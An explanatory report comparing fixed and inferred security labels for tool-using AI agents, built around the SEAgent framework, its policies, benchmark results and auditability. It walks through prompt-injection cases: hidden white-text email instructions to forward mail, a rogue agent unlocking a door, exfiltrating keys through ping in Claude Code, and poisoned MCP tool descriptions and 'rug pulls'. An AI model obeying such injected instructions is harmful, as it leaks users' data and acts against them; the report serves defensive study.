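# Fixed or inferred security attributes for AI agents, tools and data, and what the choice means for auditing

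## What are security attributes, and how can they be set?

A security attribute, or label, is a value that a computer system attaches to a user, a program or a piece of data and uses in its access rules to decide whether to allow an action. For example, someone without clearance cannot open a file marked "secret". The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, describes a security attribute as an abstraction that represents the basic properties of an entity "with respect to safeguarding information". Developers now attach such labels to AI agents, to the tools that agents use and to the text that agents read. An agent from an unknown supplier might carry the label "unverified", and a mailbox might carry the label "personal".

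Either a person chooses these values or a procedure computes them, before the agent starts or while it works. How and when these values are set affects security and how much an outsider can find out about why the system allowed one action and blocked another.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects an LLM to tools and runs it in a loop. The model receives the user's request and writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "send email" with an address and a body. The program executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before its next step. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) formally describes this loop, in which a round ends once the model requests no further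 call.

Suppose an assistant has tools for reading an inbox, searching the web, writing to a calendar and sending email. Its user asks it to go through the unread mail and enter any meetings in the calendar. One of the two unread messages is an invitation from the user's manager to a budget review on Thursday at three. The other is from a stranger and looks like a newsletter, but it contains a paragraph in white text on a white background that instructs AI assistants to forward the manager's recent mail to an outside address.

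The white paragraph is a prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions that someone places in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. It can work because both messages reach the model the same way the user's request does, as text in the context. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf.

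Messages like the stranger's already circulate. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants. An attacker doesn't need white letters either. OpenAI observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so the stranger could write a plausible business request, and a filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find none.

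### Why the check sits outside the model

Training a model to resist such messages helps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security companies, accepts this but argues that training alone cannot secure the system. A model's behaviour can vary from one run to the next, and even a model that always gives the same output for the same input can go wrong when an attacker alters the input. The paper proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, as a component that might do anything, and enforcing limits from outside. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a similar rule of thumb, that anything an agent can do at a user's request can also result from a model's mistake or an attacker's injection.

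The outside check is called a reference monitor. It intercepts every tool call before execution and checks it against a policy, a set of rules that use the attributes and the proposed action to decide whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The simplest policy would be to ask every time. Microsoft objects that constant approval requests scale poorly and make people less vigilant, and they also defeat most of the purpose of having an agent.

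A monitor that checks only the tool's name can't do much better. If it blocks the assistant from sending email, it stops the theft but also a reply to the manager. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to refund Bob, an attacker's note in the transaction history tells it to pay Eve, and both payments go through the same tool. A rule about the tool can't distinguish the two payments unless somebody lists every legitimate payee in advance. Attributes provide the missing information, such as where the text that prompted a call came from, or who may read the data inside the call.

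### The vocabulary of access control

The two main attributes are integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is how far one can trust data or a component to be free of an attacker's influence. The manager's invitation has high integrity. The stranger's newsletter has low integrity, and so do web search results, since anyone can publish a page. Confidentiality concerns who may learn a piece of data, and its value can be a word such as "public" or a list of permitted readers.

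The stranger's plan violates both integrity and confidentiality, because untrusted text triggers the sending and private mail leaves the company. Often only one is at stake. Microsoft describes an inbox with a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a message from Marco, a curious colleague who isn't permitted to see the figures. An assistant told to deal with unanswered mail may send Marco the numbers just to be helpful. An integrity rule aimed at attackers would not prevent this, since nobody is attacking, but a list of permitted readers on Priya's message would. Computer security has separate classical models for the two concerns, both from the 1970s. NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, names the Bell-LaPadula policy for confidentiality and the Biba policy for integrity.

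Access rules that use such values are a form of attribute-based access control. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as granting or denying requests by checking attributes of the subject (here the assistant), the object (the mailbox), the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. This is practical because a new tool can be added by labelling it, without rewriting the rules.

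*Mandatory access control (MAC)* limits who can change the labels and the rules. Under NIST's definition, a central authority makes the policy, and a subject that has received access to information cannot pass it to unauthorised parties, change security attributes, choose the attributes of newly created objects or alter the rules. For agents, the ban on changing security attributes matters most, because without it an attacker who had gained influence over the assistant could have it mark the stranger's newsletter as trusted. A system can be both attribute-based and mandatory, as is SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' framework.

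### Four ways to set an attribute

An administrator can fix the label before the run. In the example, the administrator marks the inbox tool "untrusted" because strangers can write to it, and adds a rule that untrusted output must not lead to sending or writing. The rule blocks the stranger's forwarding request, but it also blocks the calendar entry for the budget review, because both messages come from the same tool and the label applies to the whole tool. SEAgent uses fixed labels of this kind. A label is fixed if it can't change during the run, regardless of who or what chose it. For their tests, Ji and colleagues had a language model draft the labels and people correct them before any agent ran.

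The system can also compute labels during the run by a fixed rule. Suppose the mail server marks messages from the company's own directory "trusted" and all others "untrusted". Anything that draws on several sources takes the least trusted label. An assistant that has opened only the manager's invitation may write to the calendar, but it loses that permission once it opens the newsletter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of defences, calls this deterministic taint. This report's term for the resulting label is "propagated label".

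A language model can set a label's value. For example, a second model can read the user's request and the proposed call, then classify whether the request justifies the call's arguments. The value would presumably be "yes" for a calendar entry on Thursday at three and "no" for an email to an unknown outside address. Ma and colleagues use five such labels and apply a fixed list of rules to turn their values into a verdict.

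The system can also compute the label from past behaviour. It keeps a trust score for the assistant, which rises with each uneventful action and drops when someone reports a bad one. Above some threshold, the assistant may send email without asking. When the newsletter arrives, the score reflects last month's work and contains no information about either of the two messages.

The last two ways produce inferred attributes, which are estimates. The word "dynamic", common in this literature, causes confusion because it covers both of those ways and propagation as well. NIST uses "dynamic attribute association" for labels that follow stated policies as information is created and combined, which is close to propagation. In the same catalogue, "dynamic privilege management" includes automatically adjusting a user's rights outside normal working hours. Ji and colleagues use the term dynamic inference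 for estimates drawn from sources such as an agent's execution history.

These attributes differ greatly in how predictable they are. Anyone who has the propagation rule and the messages will work out the same value for a propagated label, so the only uncertainty is which messages will arrive. An auditor with the formula and the complete history can also recompute a trust score, but predicting it is harder, because the score may be above the threshold when a newsletter arrives on Monday and below it when the same newsletter arrives on Tuesday. Even complete records may not be enough to reproduce a model's judgement, since a second run on the same inputs can return a different value. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects for this reason to using a safety model as the monitor, since the rest of the system would then have to rely on an "unpredictably probabilistic" component.

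Mixed designs can be partly audited in advance. In MetaPermit, a model chooses values for five labels, each with two to four options. This makes 96 combinations, and fixed rules assign each one exactly one verdict. An auditor could read the whole table in an afternoon, but can't know which row the model will pick for a given call. Ma and colleagues found that decisions were 31% more consistent than when a model issued the verdict directly, though the model's choice of values can still vary.

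### Four parts of auditability

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions, both during and after execution. It helps to divide the idea further, because a design can do well on one part and badly on another. An auditor may want to:

- predict a decision before the system makes it;
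- reconstruct it afterwards, with the inputs and labels as they stood at the time;
- explain it by a stated rule;
- attribute it to a responsible person.

Work on agent auditing tends to leave out prediction. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets five questions for an audit after deployment: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The first two correspond to reconstruction, the third is close to explanation, and the fourth is attribution. The fifth supports all the others, since a log that someone can edit without detection is weak evidence.

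A log can easily omit what an auditor needs to reconstruct a run. Nian and colleagues imagine a log that shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email. The log omits that the agent first tried a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a human approved the rewritten version. Without those steps, nobody can tell a clean run from a successful attempt to get around the policy. They also prove that if the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the record whether the system complied, however many events it contains. A security label is such a field. An auditor can look up a missing fixed label in that day's configuration, but a missing label that a model inferred may be unrecoverable, because the model may give a different answer when asked again.

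Refusals need explanations as much as permissions do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system that cannot explain what it blocks cannot distinguish its correct refusals from its incorrect ones. If the budget review never reaches the calendar and the entry reads "denied because the inbox is untrusted", the user at least knows which label to dispute. The entry "denied because the arguments do not match the request" also cites a rule, but it explains much less because it does not show why the model classified them as a mismatch.

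*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The same problem arises in tracing who is responsible for a label. NIST tells organisations to audit changes to attributes and to let only authorised individuals, or processes acting for them, make such changes, so a well-kept fixed label comes with a record of who is responsible for it. A trust score such as 0.61 is calculated by a formula, so responsibility for it has to fall on whoever chose the formula and the threshold, and that person may never have heard of the assistant.

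### Consistent decisions can be wrong

A deterministic system gives the same decision whenever the recorded inputs are the same, but that decision can still be wrong. If the administrator marks web search "trusted" by accident, every poisoned page gets through, and the log will show that the monitor applied its rules correctly.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a similar problem. It required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let "ping", a command for testing network connections, run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack that hid a prompt in a code file. The prompt led the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that ping performs. The permission for ping had been fixed in advance, and it was wrong. Fixed labels can also be too strict, and they repeat that error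 just as regularly. In one test, SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks because the Wikipedia tool was labelled untrusted, and it would block the same sequence of calls again as long as the label stayed in place. Propagated labels can be consistently wrong too. A verified sender address establishes where the manager's invitation came from, but if a thief has taken over the manager's account, the rule will always label the thief's mail "trusted".

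Determinism makes errors easier to find and fix. A wrong label produces the same wrong result in every test, and one correction removes it everywhere. A model's error may appear in some runs and not others, so a tester can miss it and cannot be sure that a fix has worked. Determinism also helps attackers, because they can exploit the same gap repeatedly until someone closes it.

SEAgent's labels cannot change at run time. Ji and colleagues write that inferring attributes during the run, for example by monitoring execution history, could make the framework more adaptable and more precise. They say the fixed design ensures deterministic and auditable enforcement, which they consider especially valuable in safety-critical uses. They built and tested only the fixed version, so they expect the benefit of inference but have not demonstrated it. Their comparison also leaves out propagation, which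 seems to matter in the inbox example. If the assistant opens the manager's invitation and enters the meeting before it opens the newsletter, the propagated label allows the entry, whereas the fixed label blocked it, and an auditor with the rule and the log can still work out why.

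## How does an agent system with fixed attributes decide what to allow?

SEAgent (Ji et al., January 2026) decides whether to allow a tool call using labels assigned before the run and a record of which agents and tools have passed information to one another since the user's request. Its built-in rules consider where information came from and where it is about to go, but not how messages are worded, so the phrasing of an injection does not affect the decision.

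### The labels

SEAgent labels tools, agents and retrieval databases. A retrieval database is a collection of documents that an agent searches for passages relevant to a request.

| Item | Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Object | local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | low, moderate, high |
| Tool | Integrity | trusted, unfiltered |
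| Tool | Privacy | general, personal |
| Agent | Integrity | trusted, unfiltered |
| Retrieval database | Integrity | trusted, unfiltered |
| Retrieval database | Privacy | general, personal |

The object is what the tool acts on, which can be the local machine, an outside service or a physical device such as a lock. The values for action resemble Linux file permissions. A "read" tool changes nothing, a "write" tool changes stored data or settings, and an "execute" tool triggers an action, such as sending a message or making a payment. For sensitivity, Ji and colleagues adapted a NIST standard for rating the harm a security failure could do. They reserve "high" for operations that could do irreversible damage, lose money, endanger someone or expose private data.

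Integrity and privacy describe the tool's output. "Unfiltered" output is raw text that may contain an injection, and "personal" output may contain data such as health records or passwords. The tool that unlocks a door has high sensitivity but trusted output, because it returns only a status message. A tool that reads email also has high sensitivity, but its output is unfiltered and personal.

A tool can have any of 108 combinations of these values. An agent has only one attribute, which is "trusted" if the agent comes from a verified source. An unverified agent from a public hub is "unfiltered", because it may contain malicious instructions that the user can't see.

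### The graph of a round

During each round, SEAgent builds a directed graph of how information passes between the user, agents, tools and databases. The graph begins with the user, the agent that receives the request, and an arrow from the user to the agent. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds a node for that call, stores the call's arguments in it and draws an arrow to it from the agent. If the tool returns a result, SEAgent adds an arrow back to the agent. It also adds an arrow from sender to recipient for each message between agents, and from the database to the agent for each retrieved passage.

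Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a phone assistant. The user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent remove an app. The messaging agent passes the instruction on, and the settings agent tries to call the uninstall tool. By then the graph contains a route from the tool that fetched the message, through both agents, to the uninstall tool.

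An arrow shows only that information could have influenced the recipient. The graph would look the same even if the settings agent had a good reason to remove the app. This makes the record simple to build, since nobody has to work out what caused the model's decision, but the rules then treat every possible influence as a real one.

### Rules about routes

Each policy has three lines. This one, from the tests, deals with unverified agents:

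| Line | Content in this policy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | deny | Blocks the call. The alternatives are "allow" and "ask". |
| Path | any agent A, then a wildcard, then any tool B | Describes the route to look for in the graph. |
| Rule | A has "unfiltered" integrity, and B's sensitivity is not "low" | Limits the policy to routes whose labels meet the condition. |

The test configuration has three more policies, which also deny:

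- Unfiltered output from an external tool must not lead to a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity.
- Personal data from a highly sensitive tool must not lead to a call to the email tool.
- Content from an unfiltered retrieval database must not lead to a call to any tool of moderate or high sensitivity.

None of the four policies uses a tool's arguments. Ji and colleagues left arguments out because an attacker may be able to manipulate them, and they showed the risk using CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone while another processes untrusted text. A homeowner asked CaMeL to let a daughter into the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that replaced her ID, so CaMeL carried out the planned tool calls with the wrong ID. SEAgent's labels would block this because an unfiltered message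 would lead to a highly sensitive operation, but they would also block the request if the message contained the daughter's real ID.

An administrator can still use text patterns in the policy language to set conditions on arguments, for example to permit email only to company addresses.

When an agent proposes a call, the decision engine sorts the policies from most to least specific, putting those with fewer wildcards and more explicit nodes first. It then checks them in order and stops at the first policy whose route appears in the graph and whose condition is true. That policy's goal becomes the verdict. An administrator can add a narrow exception to a broad ban because the engine will check the exception first.

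SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, whereas SELinux, the Linux access-control system that inspired the policy syntax, refuses anything that no rule permits. Gaps in SEAgent's policies can therefore let harmful calls through. For example, the first policy in the list above applies only to output from external tools, but Ji and colleagues label the command-line terminal in one benchmark as a local tool with unfiltered output. Malicious text in a file that the agent displays in the terminal could then lead to a bank transfer that matches none of the four policies.

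Names can cause similar gaps. The email policy refers to one particular tool, so a second messaging tool would need its own policy. *The Same Zero* (2026), a comparison of defences for tool-using agents, reports such a gap in its own system. The system checked argument fields with names such as "recipient", but the fields in the benchmark's email tool were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

The wildcard also needs a precise definition. SEAgent's published pseudocode compares a pattern only with routes of the same length, which would make the wildcard stand for exactly one node. The policies would then miss both the text-message attack, whose route passes through two agents, and a direct call from an unverified agent to a dangerous tool. Ji and colleagues clearly intend the policies to cover both cases, so the working code presumably lets the wildcard stand for any number of nodes, including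 none. Anyone who wanted to predict the system's decisions would have to check the code.

### One decision from start to finish

Ji and colleagues trace one attack through the whole system. A user installs a web browser agent from a third-party source on a system that already has a smart-lock agent. Hidden instructions in the browser agent make it ask other agents to unlock the front door whenever the user runs a search.

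1. Before the run, the browser agent has the label "unfiltered", because nobody has verified it. The unlock tool has "high" sensitivity, because it affects the user's safety.
2. The user asks the browser agent to search the web. The graph now contains the user, the browser agent and an arrow between them.
3. The browser agent sends its request to the smart-lock agent, and SEAgent adds an arrow from one to the other.
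4. The smart-lock agent accepts the request and proposes a call to the unlock tool. SEAgent adds the call to the graph but does not execute it yet.
5. The decision engine goes through the policies. Those that begin with a tool's output or a database find no route, since no tool has returned anything and no agent has searched a database.
6. The policy on unverified agents does find a route, from the browser agent through the smart-lock agent to the unlock tool. Both parts of its condition are true, so the verdict is "deny".
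7. The door stays locked, and the user sees a warning.

The smart-lock agent is an ordinary, trusted agent and may normally use the unlock tool. If the user had asked it directly, the graph would have contained no unfiltered source and the door would have opened. SEAgent can distinguish the two cases without changing any labels because the graph records where the request came from. If it checked only the labels on the tool and the calling agent, it would make the same decision in both cases.

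The attack can also come through an honest browser agent if a web page contains the injection. The route then begins with the search tool, whose output is external and unfiltered, and the policy on external tools blocks it.

### What can change in a system with fixed labels

The graph changes with every step, so SEAgent may allow a call at the start of a round and refuse the same call a minute later. SEAgent deletes the graph at the end of the round. Otherwise, a web search in one round would remain connected to everything the user asked for later, and a harmless request for a photo could look like an attack. SEAgent also clears the agent's context, because a malicious search result could contain instructions for the agent to follow at the next request. If that text stayed in the context, the new graph would have no record of it.

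SEAgent has a separate memory so that the agent does not forget everything after each request. The memory stores every user request and tool result with a number and its source. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored history and returns the numbers of the entries that seem relevant. SEAgent copies those entries into the agent's context and adds their sources to the new graph, so an untrusted web page is still untrusted when it is retrieved. The model cannot rewrite an entry because it can return only numbers.

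Ji and colleagues use this to argue that memory adds no new way to attack the system, since any malicious entry must have come from a user, a tool or a database that the policies already cover. But their formula for rebuilding the graph connects a returned entry to the tool that produced it without restoring the earlier route into that tool. Suppose an agent passes text from a web page to a tool with trusted output, and the tool's result repeats some of that text. The graph still shows the web page within the same round, but if the model later recalls only the tool's result, the graph shows a trusted source.

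The memory model also makes decisions harder to predict. For example, a user might look up restaurants on the web and then, in a second request, ask the agent to reserve a table. If the model recalls the search result, the graph will contain an unfiltered external source and SEAgent may block the reservation. If it doesn't, SEAgent will allow a reservation, but the agent may no longer be able to identify the restaurant the user meant. An auditor with a record of the recalled entries can reconstruct the decision afterwards.

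Users can change the policies too. Under an "ask" policy, SEAgent shows the user the suspicious route with a short explanation. The user can refuse, allow the action for this round or always allow the pattern. Choosing "always allow" permanently adds an "allow" policy for that exact route and gives it priority over the others. This is in tension with mandatory access control, in which a central authority makes the rules. It could also permit more than the user intended. Someone who chooses "always allow" to open a door for an expected guest may also allow a later malicious request along the same route, unless the new policy also restricts the arguments. All four test policies deny actions without asking, so the experiments don't show how people use these prompts or what their exceptions let through.

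### Tests against attacks

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs tools in separate compartments under a central hub. They used two public benchmarks that place malicious instructions in the data an agent reads.

AgentDojo has 74 tools and tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded in 39.14% of cases overall, ranging from 10.42% in travel to 84.13% in Slack. IsolateGPT reduced the overall rate to 0.82%, and SEAgent reduced the rate to 0% in all four areas.

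InjecAgent has 80 tools, and its attacks try either to trigger a harmful action or to collect private data and email it out. Ji and colleagues added a third group, in which the malicious text comes from a retrieval database. SEAgent again had 0% attack success in all nine categories. Against IsolateGPT, the database attacks succeeded between 42.98% and 54.55% of the time when its hub read the poisoned text, because its isolation doesn't cover that step.

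They also counted how often a SEAgent policy intervened. Among attacks aimed at physical harm, a policy intervened in 17.06% of cases, while the undefended agent had fallen for 21.76%. The two figures differed by at most five percentage points in every category. When no policy intervened, the model apparently ignored the injection by itself. SEAgent's 0% attack success rate is therefore due both to the model, which resists many attacks, and to the monitor, which stops the others.

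A defence that relies on the model refusing attacks can weaken when conditions change. *The Same Zero* found that a defence that only hardened the agent's instructions had 0% attack success in one test environment, because the model refused the attacks, but let through 1.9% in AgentDojo's banking suite. A SEAgent policy blocks a matching route however persuasive the injection is, but it depends on correct labels. Ji and colleagues' research question is how well SEAgent works "given proper labels", so SEAgent's zeros don't measure security when someone has labelled a tool wrongly.

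The undefended figure of 39.14% also depends heavily on the model. *Kairos* (2026), which evaluates another external monitor, reports average AgentDojo attack success of 47.0%, 28.3% and 32.3% for three undefended agents. In the banking suite alone, Ji and colleagues measured 51.39%, while *The Same Zero* measured 4.3%. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found 0% for two recent models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although it tried only one kind of attack on 20 combinations of task and injection. The tests also used different attacks, so these numbers don't rank the models, but they do mean that a fall of 39 percentage points doesn't predict how much SEAgent would help a current agent. It might still help, since the two models in *aiAuthZ* made seven tool calls on the attacker's behalf before its gateway blocked them.

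### What the AgentDojo result leaves out

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses AgentDojo to measure attack success, utility under attack and clean utility, which is the share of user tasks that an agent completes when nobody attacks it. Ji and colleagues report neither utility measure for AgentDojo, so a system that blocked every tool call would have a perfect score in their table.

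Other evaluations show that a low attack success rate can hide a large drop in completed tasks. In *The Same Zero*, a defence that limits the agent to a selection of tools had 0.0% attack success in the banking suite, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. *CT0* (2026) tested a guard that looks for fixed text patterns. The guard stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without it. The loss in *aiAuthZ* was smaller. Its strict list of approved payees reduced clean utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

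SEAgent's AgentDojo labels suggest that it would also fail to complete some tasks, including creating the calendar entry in the inbox example. The tool that fetches received email is labelled as external with unfiltered output, the tool that creates a calendar event is labelled as a write operation of moderate sensitivity, and the policy on external tools forbids calling the second after the first. The same policy would stop an agent from replying to a message it had read. The number of benchmark tasks affected is unknown, but these are among the most ordinary tasks for an email assistant.

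### Tests on harmless tasks

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools, 214 tasks and no attackers. Each task is a conversation in which the agent has to produce the next tool call. This format made a fair comparison difficult, because IsolateGPT has its own memory and the earlier turns might already trigger a policy. Ji and colleagues therefore switched off SEAgent's memory and had a language model combine each conversation into a single request. Correctness is the percentage of tool calls and arguments that match the expected answer.

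| Tools in task | Correct, undefended | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | False positives, IsolateGPT | False positives, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAgent does much better here than IsolateGPT and about as well as a system with no defence. The 5.13% represents two tasks, which implies a group of about 39. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%.

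The labels also partly explain the low rate. Only external tools with unfiltered output can trigger the main injection policy, and many of API-Bank's tools are local. Even its search engine is labelled "local", so an agent can run a search and then change a medical record without matching the policy. Both false positives came from the Wikipedia tool, which is external. An assistant that mostly handles email and web pages would start forbidden routes far more often.

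Ji and colleagues then ran API-Bank in its original form, with the earlier turns in SEAgent's memory. Average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. They call this a modest difference, but the average conceals a large loss in one group:

| Tools in task | Correct, undefended | Correct, SEAgent with memory |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% |
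| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% |

The memory model may have failed to recall something the two-tool tasks needed. Policies may also have blocked legitimate calls. Ji and colleagues don't report false positives for this version, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Memory also made short tasks slower and more expensive. A one-tool task took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83 and used about a third more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

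### Systems with several agents

The evidence is thinnest for systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks by untrusted agents, so they used the smart-lock attack as a case study, showing that SEAgent blocks it and explaining why. The explanation is convincing for any attack that takes a similar route, but a single case doesn't provide a success rate. They also didn't run an experiment on malicious users, and rely instead on SEAgent giving each user a separate graph and memory.

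The test of usefulness with several agents used an Amazon Web Services benchmark with 30 travel-planning tasks and 30 mortgage tasks. With SEAgent, the agents achieved 74.24% of their goals in travel and 63.11% in mortgages, compared with 71.97% and 52.46% in a system where agents exchange messages freely and have no defence. SEAgent also used about a third fewer tokens, because its memory passes on only selected entries instead of the full history.

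These gains come from the memory, however. A language model simulated the benchmark's tools, and the tool descriptions had too little detail to base labels on, so Ji and colleagues left out the labels and did not enforce any policy. They ran the decision engine only to time its checks, which took less than a hundredth of a second on average. The test therefore doesn't measure how often fixed labels would block legitimate cooperation between agents. This matters because the policy on unverified agents blocks every request that leads from such an agent to a moderately or highly sensitive tool, so a travel planner from an unverified supplier could never get a booking agent to book anything.

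### The argument for fixed labels

Ji and colleagues argue for fixed labels in high-assurance uses on the grounds of determinism and auditability. The determinism follows from the design, because the decision engine contains no language model and no random step. The same graph, labels and policies will always produce the same verdict. But the agent's own choices and the memory model's selection determine what the graph contains, so the same request can lead to different verdicts on different days.

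SEAgent also provides useful material for an audit, because each refusal corresponds to a particular route and policy, and an "ask" prompt shows both to the user. An auditor would still need to know which labels, user exceptions and recalled memories were in force at the time. Ji and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reconstruct decisions from logs, or whether users understood the warnings.

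The experiments mainly support the claim that fixed labels can be enough. With four short policies and human-checked labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks and wrongly blocked two tasks in a third. This weakens the case for inferring labels during the run, at least against attacks of this kind. The experiments don't test whether fixed labels are better than inferred ones. That would require running SEAgent with each kind of label on the same tasks, under the same policies, and counting completed tasks as well as attacks.

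## What is lost when attributes cannot change?

A fixed label has to suit everything a tool returns for as long as the tool is in use. This is easy for a tool that reports today's date, but much harder for an inbox that receives messages from both managers and strangers, or for a tool that its supplier can rewrite after it is labelled.

### One label for a whole inbox

With SEAgent, an administrator must label the whole inbox either "unfiltered" or "trusted". Under the "unfiltered" label that Ji and colleagues chose, the policy on external tools blocks the calendar entry for the budget review. It would block the entry even if the newsletter had never arrived, because the policy depends on the tool's label and not on what the tool returned.

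Suppose the administrator gets tired of missed meetings and relabels the inbox "trusted". The policy on external tools no longer applies, so the budget review reaches the calendar. The stranger's original plan still fails because of the separate policy on emailing personal data, but that policy covers only the email tool. The stranger can rewrite the white paragraph to ask the assistant to delete the manager's mail, or to copy it into a calendar event and invite an outside guest, and none of the four policies prevents either.

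| What the assistant tries after reading the mail | Inbox "unfiltered" | Inbox "trusted" |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the manager's budget review in the calendar | blocked | allowed |
| Reply to the manager | blocked | blocked |
| Forward the manager's mail to the stranger | blocked | blocked |
| Copy the manager's mail into an event with an outside guest | blocked | allowed |
| Delete the manager's mail because the newsletter said to | blocked | allowed |

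The reply to the manager fails under both labels because the inbox also has a single privacy label. The label "personal" covers both a question about lunch and a confidential forecast, and the email policy treats them alike.

A fixed label also can't change with the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs write access to only one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent doesn't need write access. A fixed label on the GitLab tool has to permit commenting for both requests or for neither.

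### Labelling each message by its sender

Labelling each message by its authenticated sender removes much of this coarseness, because an assistant that has read only the manager's invitation can then write to the calendar.

An administrator could get part of this benefit and keep fixed labels by splitting the mail tool in two. One tool, labelled "trusted", would return only mail from authenticated colleagues, and the other, labelled "unfiltered", would return everything else. An auditor could still read both labels in the configuration. But the assistant would have to deal with colleagues' mail first, because once it fetched outside mail, the graph would contain a route from an unfiltered source and SEAgent would block the calendar until the next request.

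Verifying the sender establishes which account a message came from, but not who wrote the text. In the earlier example, the thief's messages from the manager's account are labelled "trusted". The newsletter is too if the manager forwards it to ask whether the event is worth attending, because the white paragraph now arrives inside a colleague's message. The rule also blocks legitimate requests. The assistant can't enter a client's genuine invitation because it comes from outside the company. The administrator can add the client's domain to the trusted list, but then anyone who takes over an account at that client can instruct the assistant.

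### SEAgent's two false positives

In both of SEAgent's false positives on API-Bank, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues label recording health data as a highly sensitive write operation, so moving from the unfiltered Wikipedia tool to that operation matches the policy on external tools, and the decision engine applied the policy correctly.

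The policy treats any earlier lookup as a possible cause of the later call. For example, a user might ask what a normal blood pressure is, which the agent looks up on Wikipedia, and then give the agent their own reading to record. The reading came from the user, but the graph contains the same path from Wikipedia to the recording call as it would if a poisoned article had supplied the number.

Ji and colleagues suggest that in a real deployment, labelling the Wikipedia tool "trusted" would prevent such cases. The label would prevent them, but it contradicts their own labelling instructions. Under those instructions, "trusted" is only for output that a trusted third party has verified or that is highly deterministic, and everything published directly through public channels is "unfiltered". Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. Volunteers may remove a malicious edit quickly, but an attacker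 only needs it to last until the agent reads the page.

The new label would also affect much more than the two blocked tasks. It would remove the injection policy's protection from every route that starts at Wikipedia, including routes to payments or door locks if the agent has such tools. API-Bank contains no attacks, so a test on it would show the false positives disappearing but not the loss of protection. To measure that loss, someone would have to put injections into the Wikipedia results and rerun the tasks with the new label.

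The policy language allows a narrower remedy, an exception for only the route from Wikipedia to the health record. Wikipedia would stay untrusted for everything else, so a poisoned article could corrupt only the health record, although that is still a serious harm. Another narrower remedy is for the operator to give the agent a reviewed, frozen copy of Wikipedia. This would satisfy the labelling instructions, but the articles would gradually go out of date. Ji and colleagues already label API-Bank's dictionary tool as external but trusted, so an agent can look up a medical term there and then update the record.

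The remaining option is to accept the two false positives. A cautious hospital would arguably want to stop an agent that reads a page anybody can edit and then tries to change a medical record.

### Tools that change after someone has labelled them

Even a label that was right when someone chose it can become wrong later. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. A supplier's MCP server gives the agent a description of each tool it offers. The model reads these descriptions to learn how to use the tools, so whoever writes a description can also slip instructions into it.

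Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this with a tool that adds two numbers. Its description told the model to read the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and pass the contents in an extra argument called "sidenote". The programming agent Cursor did so. In a second experiment, the adding tool's description said that all email had to go to the attacker's address. Cursor then sent mail there through a separate, trusted email tool, even when the user had named a different recipient.

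A careful user might notice such a description before approving the tool, but Invariant Labs also warns of a "rug pull", in which the server shows a harmless description for approval and replaces it later. An administrator could reasonably label a tool that adds numbers "low" in sensitivity and "trusted" in output, since it returns only a sum. Both labels would remain after the rug pull.

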